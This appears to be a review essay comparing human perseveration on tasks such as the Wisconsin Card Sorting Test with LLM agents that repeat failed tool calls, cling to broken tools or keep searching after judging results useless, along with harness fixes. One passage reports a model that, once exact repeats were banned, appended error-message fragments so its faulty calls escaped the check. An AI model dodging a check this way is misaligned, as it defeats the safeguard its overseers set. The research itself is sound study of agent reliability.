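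|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the call but banned its exact text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used both the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The description came from the harness's error codes. It might state that the first attempt to find a contact failed because of an unrecognised argument name, without quoting the call. In the earlier probability tests, using this description removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, which suggests the benefit came from leaving out the call's text. The diagnosis may still help the agent find a better call.

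When the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the ban sets the probability of that last token to zero. It blocks only the last token because a corrected call often begins in the same way as the failed one. This stops exact repeats, but the model may still produce near-copies. In one task, the model had to save the result of converting 88 kilometres to miles, and it made the same faulty call five times in a row. With the ban in place, it kept the faulty call but added pieces of the error message to the end as an extra argument, so its calls no longer counted as exact repeats.

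Telling the model not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the probability of a repeat in the earlier tests, and the fall from 31% to 24% in the free runs could easily have been chance. The model may have repeated the call because it was still in the context, where the model could copy it. This is a simpler explanation than Gumaan's suggestion that forbidding something can make a model more likely to produce it, because the prohibition has to name the forbidden thing. The instruction in this experiment did not quote the failed call. It may still be worth including because it raised the share of tasks solved, though the experiment doesn't show why.

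Deleting the failure did worst, for a different reason. It returned the model to the exact context in which it had made the mistake, and a model that always picks the most likely token will make the same mistake again. This is closer to a memory disorder than to perseveration, because the agent has no record of trying the call. If the software chose tokens partly at random, as it often does, a fresh start could lead to a different call. Gumaan's rule for harness designers is that the context must change after a failure, and the change must not be the failed action itself.

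Neither the description nor the ban helped this model solve more tasks. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool, and changing the record of failures would not fix that. With only 24 tasks, small differences in success also mean little. Gumaan also points out that an agent that gets out of a loop may try new calls that do more damage than the repeated one.

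### Repetition in larger agents

The effect was smaller in larger models. In the office tasks, the corrective gain for the three SmolLM2 models rose from −23.92 nats for the smallest to −13.91 for the largest. The larger models copied less, but they did not make better use of the error message. A line through all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against treating it as a prediction. The results are good evidence about models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and a reason to run the same test on larger ones, but they can't show whether the strongest current agents have the problem.

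More capable agents also sometimes repeat themselves, but it is harder to tell why. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government AI institutes from several countries. In the cybersecurity part, two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, attempted hacking exercises, and both solved more than half of the easier set. Model E made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, compared with 12.4% for Model F. The gap was much wider in their written reasoning, where consecutive steps were nearly identical at some point in 55.3% of Model E's attempts and 3.6% of Model F's. Model F gave up more often.

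Some of the repetition in these figures may not be a fault. The definition doesn't require the repeated call to have failed, and the report's example is an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be a sensible way to travel in a text game. In another example, an agent twice said it was giving up because the system was not responding, and each time called the tool for giving up. If the harness failed to act on the first call, the second was reasonable. The counts show that repetition is common enough to investigate, but not that copying causes it.

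Making an agent's output more random is an obvious way to break a loop, but the same tests suggest that an agent can stop repeating itself without getting closer to an answer. Raising Model E's temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, increased the number of different tool calls it tried by about 142% but lowered its average score by about 39%.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that a different kind of randomness, errors in perception, can help. Their agents had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which some of the four moving parts block others. The agent chose a part to move, observed the result and tried again, for up to 20 steps. When OpenAI's o1 model controlled a real robot, it succeeded in 80% of trials whether it was given ordinary camera images or a perfect written description of the parts. But it reached that rate in 11 steps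 with the images and 15 with the description, although the images led it to misjudge the result of a move about 22% of the time, compared with 5% for the description.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misjudgements were helping. They tested this in a simulation by sometimes giving a GPT-4o agent the opposite of its move's true result. With accurate reports, the agent opened the box in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it opened the box in about two thirds of trials, 2.85 times as often. With more false reports than that, its success rate fell.

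Repeated sequences of three or more moves appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports, and were about 26% less common when 40% of reports were false. Zenkri and Brock suggest that after a failed move, an accurate report shows the agent the same state as before, so nothing prompts it to try something else, whereas a false report changes what it sees. This agrees with Gumaan's finding that deleting a failure leaves an agent in the same context, where it is likely to make the same choice.

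The link between loops and failure is only a correlation, though. A trial that ends early in success gives the agent less time to repeat a sequence, so success could be a cause of fewer loops as well as a result. GPT-4o and o1 are also old models now, and endless repetition was rare among newer models in the robot tasks of *ICLWorld*. It would also be strange to build false reports into a real agent when its harness could change the context without misleading it.

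### A trace that engineers can edit

In both patients with recurrent perseveration and small agents that repeat failed calls, a trace of the last response outweighs the information that should replace it, and repetition strengthens the trace. But the two groups respond differently to similar interventions.

In Cohen and Dehaene's patients, the influence of an earlier response faded quickly over subsequent trials. Text in an agent's context doesn't fade like that. When Gumaan moved the failure ahead of the successful steps that had preceded it, so that it was no longer the most recent event, the log-probability of a repeat fell by only 0.88 nats. The tasks were short, though, and a failure many steps back might have less influence.

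LS also did better when a cue pointed strongly to the right word, whereas an error message naming the right argument barely affected the chance that a model would repeat its call. This comparison is less exact because LS heard part of the actual answer. A closer test would start the correct call for the model and check whether the model could finish it.

The best-supported explanation of the patients' errors is that the new response is too weak. In the models, recording the failure made the correct call more likely, because the correct and failed calls shared most of their text, but it raised the likelihood of the failed call more. That is closer to the old response being too strong, an explanation with less support in patients. On this evidence, the agent's repetition is not a real analogue of recurrent perseveration, even though both involve competition between an old response and a new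 one.

A therapist has to strengthen the patient's next word, but an engineer can have the harness remove the failed call from the context before the model's next step and leave a note that the attempt failed. For a small agent stuck on one call, this is a better first step than rewriting the error message or adding another instruction.

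## Sorting cards by a rule that has changed

A harness can stop an agent from repeating a failed call exactly, but the agent may then keep sending slightly different calls to the same broken service. Such an agent is stuck on a way of responding, called a set, rather than on one action. The standard test for this problem in people is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg published in 1948.

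The examiner lays out four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person takes cards one at a time from a deck of 128 and places each with a key card. The rule is to match by colour, shape or number, but the examiner doesn't reveal which, and says only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. The test ends when the person has completed six of these runs, called categories, or has used the whole deck.

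Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape. The next five cards might go like this:

| Card | Person places it with | Rule the person followed | Examiner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four green crosses | Two green stars | Colour | Incorrect |
| One blue star | Four blue circles | Colour | Incorrect |
| Two yellow triangles | Two green stars | Number | Incorrect |
| Three red circles | Four blue circles | Shape | Correct |
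| Four yellow stars | Three yellow crosses | Colour | Incorrect |

The person could not have avoided the first error, because nothing had signalled the change. The second is a clear perseverative error. The third is wrong too, but the person has at least dropped the old rule and is looking for a new one.

Researchers score such a run in different ways. Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance*, count every wrong choice that matches the previous rule, so this run has three perseverative errors. Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, count an error as perseverative only when the person repeats a rule right after feedback to drop it, so only the second card counts.

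### The test before and after frontal surgery

The psychologist Brenda Milner made the test famous as a measure of frontal lobe damage. In *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting* (1963), she gave it to 71 people before and after surgery for epilepsy, and to 23 others who had already had their operations. Brain scanners did not exist yet, but the surgeons drew what they had removed, so Milner could compare people who had lost different parts of the brain.

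Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, gives the averages from a chapter that Milner published in 1964:

| Where surgeons removed tissue | Categories completed, before → after | Total errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal lobe (its upper, outer part) | 3.3 → 1.4 | 54.9 → 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal (above the eyes) and temporal lobes | 5.3 → 4.9 | 24.7 → 27.6 |
| Back of the brain | 4.5 → 4.6 | 39.8 → 31.0 |

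Only the dorsolateral group became much worse after surgery. It was the weakest group beforehand, but comparing each group with its own earlier scores allows for that. These figures are total errors, so they don't show how much of the decline was perseveration.

Later researchers doubted that the test measures frontal damage specifically, because some people with definite frontal damage did well on it and some with damage elsewhere did badly. To try to settle the question, Stuss and colleagues tested 46 people who each had a single area of damage, 35 of them in or near the frontal lobes. They left out anyone with severe aphasia or obvious spatial neglect, since either could ruin a score for other reasons.

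In this group, people with damage to the dorsolateral frontal lobes or the upper part of the frontal lobes' inner surface completed fewer categories on the test and perseverated more than healthy people. People with damage confined to the lower part of the inner surface did about as well as healthy people on the standard measures. A poor score is therefore reasonable evidence of frontal damage once other explanations have been excluded, but a good score doesn't rule it out.

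Stuss and colleagues also varied the instructions. After the standard test, they told everyone that the possible rules were colour, shape and number. In a final round, they also told the patients each time the rule changed, though not what the new rule was. All the groups improved, with minor exceptions, but those that had been impaired generally stayed impaired. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone went through the rounds in the same order.

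### Three failures behind one score

Someone who has learned to sort by colour may struggle for two reasons when the rule changes to shape. They may still be drawn to colour, or they may find it hard to attend to shape after learning that it didn't matter. Psychologists call the second problem learned irrelevance. On the ordinary card test, either problem can lead them to choose the same wrong card.

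*The rat's not for turning* (Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments that separate clinging to the old rule from learned irrelevance by replacing one of the features. To test for clinging alone, the experimenter replaces shape with a new feature, such as texture, and makes the new feature correct. Colour can still tempt the person, but they have no history of ignoring texture. To test for learned irrelevance alone, the experimenter replaces colour with texture as a distraction and makes shape correct. The old rule can no longer attract the person, because colour has gone. People who are drawn to anything new will do better on the first test and worse on the second, which complicates the results.

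In healthy people, learned irrelevance caused more difficulty than clinging. Clinging was the problem for people with prefrontal damage, schizophrenia or Huntington's disease. People with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication had both problems. Those taking levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, had trouble only with learned irrelevance. Two patients with the same card-sorting score may therefore have different problems, and a drug may relieve one problem but not the other.

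A third way to fail is to find the right rule and then lose it. Stuss and colleagues counted a "set loss" whenever someone made an error after at least three correct cards in a row. Patients with damage to the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes had the fewest set losses of any group, although they were among the worst at the test. They probably had few chances to lose a rule because they rarely got three cards right in a row.

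A perseverative error repeats a rule, but not always the same action. Kopp and colleagues tested students on a computer version in which each key card had its own button. After a student sorts a green card by colour and is told to switch, following the colour rule again means choosing the same key card and button if the next card is green, but a different key card and button if it is blue.

Students made the perseverative error on 6.1% of occasions when it required an exact repeat and on 8.2% when it did not. The difference remained when they had to switch hands between the two cards (5.7% against 8.7%), so finger fatigue or inhibition does not explain it. Kopp and colleagues think that seeing the same card and choice again reminds students that they were just wrong. In the small language models that Gumaan tested, by contrast, a failed call in the context made an exact repeat more likely.

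Kopp and colleagues also warn that a person's overall rate of perseverative errors mostly reflects how well they do on the whole test, so someone who does badly for any reason will usually have a high rate.

### Language models take the card test

The first of the recent studies on language models, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, April 2025), found that they adapted poorly. It tested six open models on a text version of the card-sorting test: Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). Each model sorted 102 cards, under 30 different wordings of the instructions. The instructions said that the rule would change, but the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

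The models chose correctly 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. A model that always followed one of the three rules would be right about a third of the time, so these scores are barely better than never shifting. Between 31% and 50% of all answers followed the previous rule, and this share did not fall as a model saw more cards under the new rule. Accuracy declined over the conversation.

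Perseveration explains some of these models' errors better than others. Qwen2 7B followed the previous rule in 50% of its answers and made other errors in only 6%. Gemma 2 9B followed the previous rule in 36% of its answers and made other errors just as often, which looks more like a failure to follow any rule consistently.

A month later, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reported much better results for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a 64-card version and compared the models with 30 healthy adults, who completed 4.7 categories on average. When the cards came as text and the models reasoned step by step, Claude completed 5.0 categories, Gemini 4.8 and GPT-4o 4.6. When the same models had to answer directly, none averaged more than 0.5.

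The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, models did badly when they could not write out their reasoning, and in the May study the same models shifted rules well when they could. Something similar can happen in people. Nilsson and colleagues cite a study in which asking people with schizophrenia to put their decisions into words improved poor set-shifting. Written reasoning has a more obvious use for a language model, though, because it stays in the context as a record of which rule the model is trying.

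To check whether the models had memorised the test, Hao and colleagues also rewrote it as a task about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons instead of shapes, colours and numbers. They got much the same results, so the models probably did not depend on familiar cards, although a model could still recognise the logic of the test.

Their counts of perseverative errors are easy to misread. Claude's best average was 6.3, but the count includes the unavoidable first error after each rule change, so a perfect player who completed five categories would still make about five. When Gemini had to answer directly from images, its count fell to 1.7 because it hardly ever found a rule to perseverate with. Stuss's patients had few set losses for a similar reason.

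Hao and colleagues then told the models to act as if they had particular frontal impairments. Claude's score fell from 5.0 categories to 1.5 when it played someone with poor inhibitory control. The researchers took the errors as a sign that the models might share some of the brain's organisation, but conceded that the models might be acting out stereotypes. The second explanation is simpler, and Schulz and Scheuber would call it extrapolation.

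By 2026 the ordinary text version had become fairly easy for the best models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) included card sorting in its NeuroCognition benchmark. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast, and three open models, Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM 4.5V and GLM 4.6V.

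In this version, the rule changes after five correct cards in a row. A rule that takes *g* cards to complete scores 5/*g*, and an unfinished rule scores zero. One wrong guess followed by five correct cards would score 5/6, or about 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. The best models matched or exceeded people on the text version, but models generally did worse with images or when the card's background colour became a fourth possible rule.

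Haznitrama and colleagues found that, with images, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. The models either drifted away from that rule or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out. Automatic notes restating the model's current guess and the latest feedback tended to help, although the effect fell just short of statistical significance even in the hardest image version. A model with this problem may need a reminder of the rule it has found more than a prompt to try a new one.

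### Tools that silently stop working

The card test gives a model one choice per card, but an agent can call several tools before it answers. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the test to such agents. On each of 90 turns, a simulated user asked the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent had three groups of tools, A, B and C, each with five tools for finding a free time. The tools had different names and descriptions but did the same job. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the other two returned only a failure message.

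The schedule was a branching tree:

- **Turns 1–15:** group A worked.
- **Turns 16–40:** group B worked.
- **Turns 41–65:** Ye copied the saved session into three branches. In one, A worked again. In another, B kept working, as a control. In the third, C worked for the first time.
- **Turns 66–90:** Ye split the A branch and the C branch into three again, in the same way.

This gave nine endpoints, which Ye labelled by the sequence of working groups, such as ABA or ABCB. Because the branches started from the same saved session, any consistent difference between them had to come from what happened after the split. Ye ran the whole tree 16 times for each of four models: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.5, and two open models from Chinese companies, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

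Ye measured adaptation with a score called Φ (phi). For each period after a possible change, *s* is the share of the agent's tool-finding calls that went to the working group, leaving aside supporting tools such as the one for comparing time zones. Φ is the product of these shares:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

If an agent sent 90% of its calls to B after the first change and 40% to C after the second, its Φ would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Φ is the chance that calls picked at random, one from each period, all went to a working tool. The score tends to fall as a run gets longer, so comparisons between models are fair only at the same endpoint.

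Ye separately recorded how many turns the agent completed. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, used the supporting tools it needed and did nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without permission. The table shows two of the endpoints, with completion measured over the last 25 turns of each.

| Model | Φ when A returned (ABA) | Turns completed | Φ when C was new (ABC) | Turns completed |
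|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2.5 | 0.31 | 99% | 0.06 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.41 | 75% | 0.38 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.45 | 74% | 0.15 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 | 100% | 0.14 | 87% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest Φ when A returned, yet it completed every turn by calling tools from several groups at once. An agent that always makes one call to the working group and one to another never fails a task, but its *s* is 0.5 in every period, so its Φ after two periods is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. GPT-5.5's Φ was close to this, at 0.27. After the change to C, it called tools from all three groups in about half its turns.

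A low Φ need not mean a failure to shift, since GPT-5.5 scored only 0.28 even in the control branch, where B kept working. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six runs, also spread its calls when C was new and completed 99% of its turns. When A returned, the model sent 97% of its calls to A.

DeepSeek usually committed early to one group of tools, so its share of correct calls in a run was close to either 1 or 0, which its average doesn't show. In one run it chose A at the start and ignored the changes to both B and C. On turn 41 it tried two A tools, noted "All failed", took a time from the tool for comparing time zones, drafted the email and finished. It did much the same on the turns that followed.

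### Which agents were perseverating

Returning to an old group counts as perseveration only if the agent had first settled on that group. Ye therefore looked for runs in which at least 80% of calls went to B just before the change to C. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In these runs, when DeepSeek missed C it went back to B 100% of the time, and Gemini did so 93% of the time. This is the closest match to what patients do on the card test.

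MiMo settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs, so holding on to B can't explain most of its failures. One transcript suggests that it mistook tool failures for information about the calendar. On turn 41 the agent went from three calls to eight, all to A and B tools. When these failed, it concluded that nobody was free that morning, so it saw no reason to look for another tool and drafted an email asking for alternative days.

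A clearer error message might correct such a mistake. Ye tried one that said the tool was temporarily unavailable, in five runs with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. Φ hardly changed for either model, so vague feedback alone is unlikely to explain their failures. Ye did not try the message with MiMo, whose failures might still come from vague feedback alone.

An agent may also avoid C because of learned irrelevance. If it tried C early on, it would have seen C fail every time. Strictly, Nilsson and colleagues call this learned non-reward, because C had always failed rather than been irrelevant. Ye's test can't distinguish this from attachment to B, but a version of Nilsson and colleagues' replacement method could. If Ye replaced C with tools the agent had never seen, only attachment to the old tools could explain a failure to switch. If Ye replaced A and B instead, only avoidance of C could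 explain it.

### What a short instruction changed

Ye then added a few sentences to the agent's instructions. They told it to keep using the tool that had succeeded most recently, to switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and not to mix groups in the same turn. Ye ran each model eight times with this "adaptive prompt":

| Model | Average Φ, without → with the prompt | Turns that missed the working group when C was new |
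|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

The prompt fixed DeepSeek's main fault. In one run that had settled on B, the agent tried B on turn 41, then A, then C, and used only C after that. GPT-5.5's Φ rose more, but this is less impressive because the prompt forbade the mixing that had kept it low. Better evidence of improvement is that GPT-5.5 no longer failed to find the working group.

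MiMo and Gemini barely responded to the instruction. Ye notes that they were also the two weakest models on a general index of capability, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. The test also cannot show whether they failed to understand the instruction or understood it and did not follow it, like some patients with frontal lobe damage who can state the right rule while breaking it.

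Describing the tools differently also changed what the agents did. In two other sets of tasks, Ye presented the tool groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud storage tools on every turn when they were described as one service, and about one per turn when they were described as rivals. Gemini also narrowed its choice, from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but encouraging it to commit didn't help because it settled on the wrong group.

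### Where the card test stops fitting

DeepSeek and Gemini Flash-Lite behaved much like patients who keep following an old rule, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Every agent in Ye's test could read its full history, including dozens of earlier calls to the old tools. The agents may have been continuing a pattern in that text, as Gumaan's small models did. Ye could check this by resuming a saved session with the old calls replaced by a short summary. If the agent then found the new group, the pattern in its context would be the more likely cause.

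People and agents respond similarly to instruction, though not identically. Stuss's patients improved when they were told the possible rules and alerted when the rule changed, but most of those who had been impaired stayed impaired. DeepSeek was given neither piece of information, yet a general strategy was enough to stop it missing the working group. This suggests that it could already shift but had not been using that ability.

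Practice may also help agents less than it helps animals, which often get faster at reversing a choice after several reversals. Ye's agents showed no such gain when A came back after two changes instead of one, and Gemini did somewhat worse, although three changes may be too few for the effect to appear.

GPT-5.5's behaviour has no counterpart in the card test, because a person who could place every card on three piles at once would never need to learn the rule. For an agent that is only looking up free times, GPT-5.5's approach is a sensible way to cope with unreliable tools, though it is slower and takes more calls. It would be a bad way to send invitations or make payments, because each working tool would repeat the action. Ye therefore recommends reporting task completion, missed working tools and the number of groups called as separate results.

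An agent that hedges may need only an instruction to use one tool at a time. An agent that keeps using a failing tool despite such an instruction needs help from outside the model. Its harness could count failures for each group of tools and remove a group that keeps failing, so the agent has to try the others.

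## Knowing that it is time to stop, and continuing

Someone who keeps following an old rule on the card-sorting test may have missed the change, or may have noticed it and carried on anyway. Some people with frontal lobe damage have clearly noticed. Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, recount two examples. Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might see the light, say "I must raise my hand!" and make no attempt to do so. Another patient, whom Baddeley described, was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he continued, saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." In the 1960s, Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber similarly observed patients who recognised their errors in card sorting and went on making them.

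### Goal neglect

Such episodes are hard to study because they are occasional and unpredictable, so Duncan and Baddeley designed a task that produces them more often. Thirteen pairs of letters or digits flash up one pair at a time, 0.4 seconds apart, with the two characters side by side. The person watches one side and repeats its letters aloud, ignoring the digits. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears briefly. A plus means the person should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left.

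Throughout the first twelve trials, 15 of 90 healthy adults ignored the sign showing which side to watch, and 14 of them kept watching the side they had started on. All 15 could state the rule correctly before and after those trials. Five of seven patients with damage largely confined to the frontal lobes also failed. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) called this failure goal neglect, meaning that a person disregards a requirement they have understood.

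Duncan and Baddeley explain it as a competition between goals. A person's goals can come from instructions, from the surroundings, or from what they are already doing, and the instructed goal sometimes loses. The number of instructions seems to matter. When 38 people also had to press a key whenever a dot appeared, those who heard about the dots first missed about three early dots in twelve trials, while those who heard about them last missed nearly seven. The groups were small, so this result needs repeating.

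The people who neglected the sign could follow it. After the first twelve trials, the experimenter asked everyone to repeat the rule, and also asked half of them after each later trial which sign they had seen. Seven of the 15 then began to follow the sign. In a later group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone who had been ignoring the sign followed it once the experimenter pointed out their errors. Once people had done the task correctly, they rarely failed again, which suggests the difficulty was in taking up the goal. But Duncan and Baddeley did not report how their frontal patients responded to such prompts.

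### Knowing and doing in OCD

People with OCD often know that their rituals are excessive but perform them anyway. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) looked for the same gap between knowledge and behavior in a task unrelated to rituals. Each second, 27 patients and 27 healthy people could press a space bar or not, and a small reward sometimes followed either way. Every two minutes, they rated how far pressing had caused the reward, from −100 (always prevented it) to 100 (always caused it).

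In one condition, a press had a 60% chance of earning a reward and doing nothing earned none. In another, a press still had a 60% chance, but doing nothing had a 30% chance. Healthy people pressed in 62% of seconds in the first condition and 38% in the second. Patients hardly changed, from 56% to 53%, although their average rating of the effect of pressing fell from 54 to 33. Across all conditions, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

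The patients who kept pressing were making the better choice, even though they seemed to be failing to act on what they knew, because pressing had no penalty and still doubled the chance of a reward. A fairer test is the condition in which the chance of a reward was 60% with or without a press. Patients also cut their pressing less than healthy people did in that condition, but across all the conditions in which pressing made no difference, the gap between the groups' pressing rates fell just short of statistical significance.

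Vaghi and colleagues also asked participants what they had done when pressing made no difference. Among those who had recognised this, 10 of 22 patients said they kept pressing, compared with 1 of 27 healthy people. Only two patients gave habit as the reason. Three said they were checking whether anything had changed, and three pressed in case the reward stopped. The last two reasons are sensible when pressing carries no penalty.

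In an earlier experiment, reported in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) had people place a bucket on a ring to catch particles flying out from the centre. The particles landed around one spot, which occasionally moved. The best strategy was to make a large adjustment when the spot moved and otherwise ignore small misses. The 24 patients' confidence rose and fell with the evidence, as it did in 25 healthy people. But after each miss, patients moved the bucket about 52% of the way to where the last particle had landed, compared with 31% for healthy people. So the patients did not act on what they knew, but they changed too readily, which is the opposite of perseveration.

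Later evidence is mixed. In *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, Seow and Gillan (2020) gave the bucket task to 437 people online and again found a weaker link between confidence and action in more compulsive people. According to *Consistency within change* (2024), however, the weaker link was accompanied by inflated confidence in the online group and by excessive adjustment in the patients. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) found no weaker link in a different task and cites two small patient studies that also found none.

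There may also be no gap between knowing and doing in OCD. Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, simulated thousands of artificial cooks who could wash their hands, check them or start cooking. The only belief that reliably distinguished the cooks that washed or checked compulsively was that washing was less effective than it really was, so they were acting on what they believed. A simulation can't show that patients hold this belief, but it shows that someone can repeat an act for a reason the experimenter never asked about. The evidence for such a gap is therefore weaker in OCD than in goal neglect.

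### A search tool that returns nothing useful

To look for such a gap in an AI agent, a researcher has to record the agent's judgments separately from its actions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that answered each question by searching ten paragraphs, two of which contained the two facts needed for the answer. An agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer.

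The researchers made the search tool fail by having it return a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs the tool never failed, and in others it failed throughout, failed from the third result onwards, or recovered after one, two or three failures. An agent would therefore do badly in some runs whether it always gave up quickly or never gave up.

At each step, the researchers recorded three things:

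- **Judgment:** they copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The agent never saw the question or the reply.
- **Belief:** for some models, they asked another copy how likely it was to succeed if it kept searching, and how likely if it answered now.
- **Action:** they noted whether the agent searched again or answered.

The researchers tested seven agents: four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to search.

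Wherever the researchers recorded judgments, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models could also tell when a result was useful. They usually recognised a relevant paragraph when it first appeared, with Qwen2.5-7B the lowest of them at 57%. Search-R1 called most real results useless too, so its judgments are weak evidence that it recognised the tool's failure.

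The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 282 questions, Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up all its actions on 282 of 284 such questions. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of them, because it already knew many of the answers. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time when made to answer, and at most 7% of the time when they kept searching.

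Mistaken beliefs about the value of searching only partly explain this failure to stop. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering immediately.

### Comparing two histories at the same step

An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to those results, or it may just answer at about that point in every run. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step after different histories. Suppose two runs have each produced five results, which the agent judged as follows:

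| Result | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useless | Useless |
| 2 | Useless | Useful |
| 3 | Useless | Useless |
| 4 | Useless | Useless |
| 5 | Useless | Useless |
| Current run of useless results | 5 | 3 |

The same number of steps has passed, and the latest result was useless in both. But in history B the tool worked at the second step, so there is less reason to think it has failed for good. An agent that keeps track of its judgments should be more likely to give up in history A. The *time-matched contrast*, Δ (delta), measures whether it does:

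Δ = P(answers now | every result so far judged useless) − P(answers now | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

If an agent answered in 40% of cases like A and 10% of cases like B, its Δ would be 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. If it answered in 40% of both kinds of case because it tends to stop around the fifth step, its Δ would be zero. The researchers combined these comparisons across decisions made after three to six results.

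Without help, all four open models had a negative Δ, from −0.11 to −0.02. This could be partly reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of earlier useful results separately. Even then, each extra useless result lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points. Δ was negative again on 300 new questions.

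Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without prompting, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. The researchers had not saved its judgments at each step, so they compared runs in which the tool failed from the start with runs in which it failed from the third result onward. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start. It still used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where, in a separate run, it had judged five results in a row useless.

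### Telling the agent more

The agents may have continued for reasons other than perseveration. They had been told to answer by interacting with the collection, but not that they were limited to eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave them more information. The table shows results for two of the models. "Correct" is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns of tool failure.

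| What the researchers added | Llama-3.1-8B: Δ | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B: Δ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.02 | 26% | −0.11 | 19% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.19 | 27% | −0.16 | 21% |
| Permission, the limit and a countdown | −0.10 | 31% | −0.18 | 33% |
| Permission and a rule to stop after five useless results | +0.09 | 27% | −0.31 | 21% |
| A running count of useless results | −0.14 | 27% | −0.24 | 36% |
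| A harness that enforced the rule | +0.37 | 33% | +0.33 | 24% |
| The limit, a countdown and the enforced rule | +0.27 | 34% | +0.21 | 38% |

Permission to answer from memory hardly changed how these two models behaved. Qwen3-8B did answer sooner, but often too soon. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

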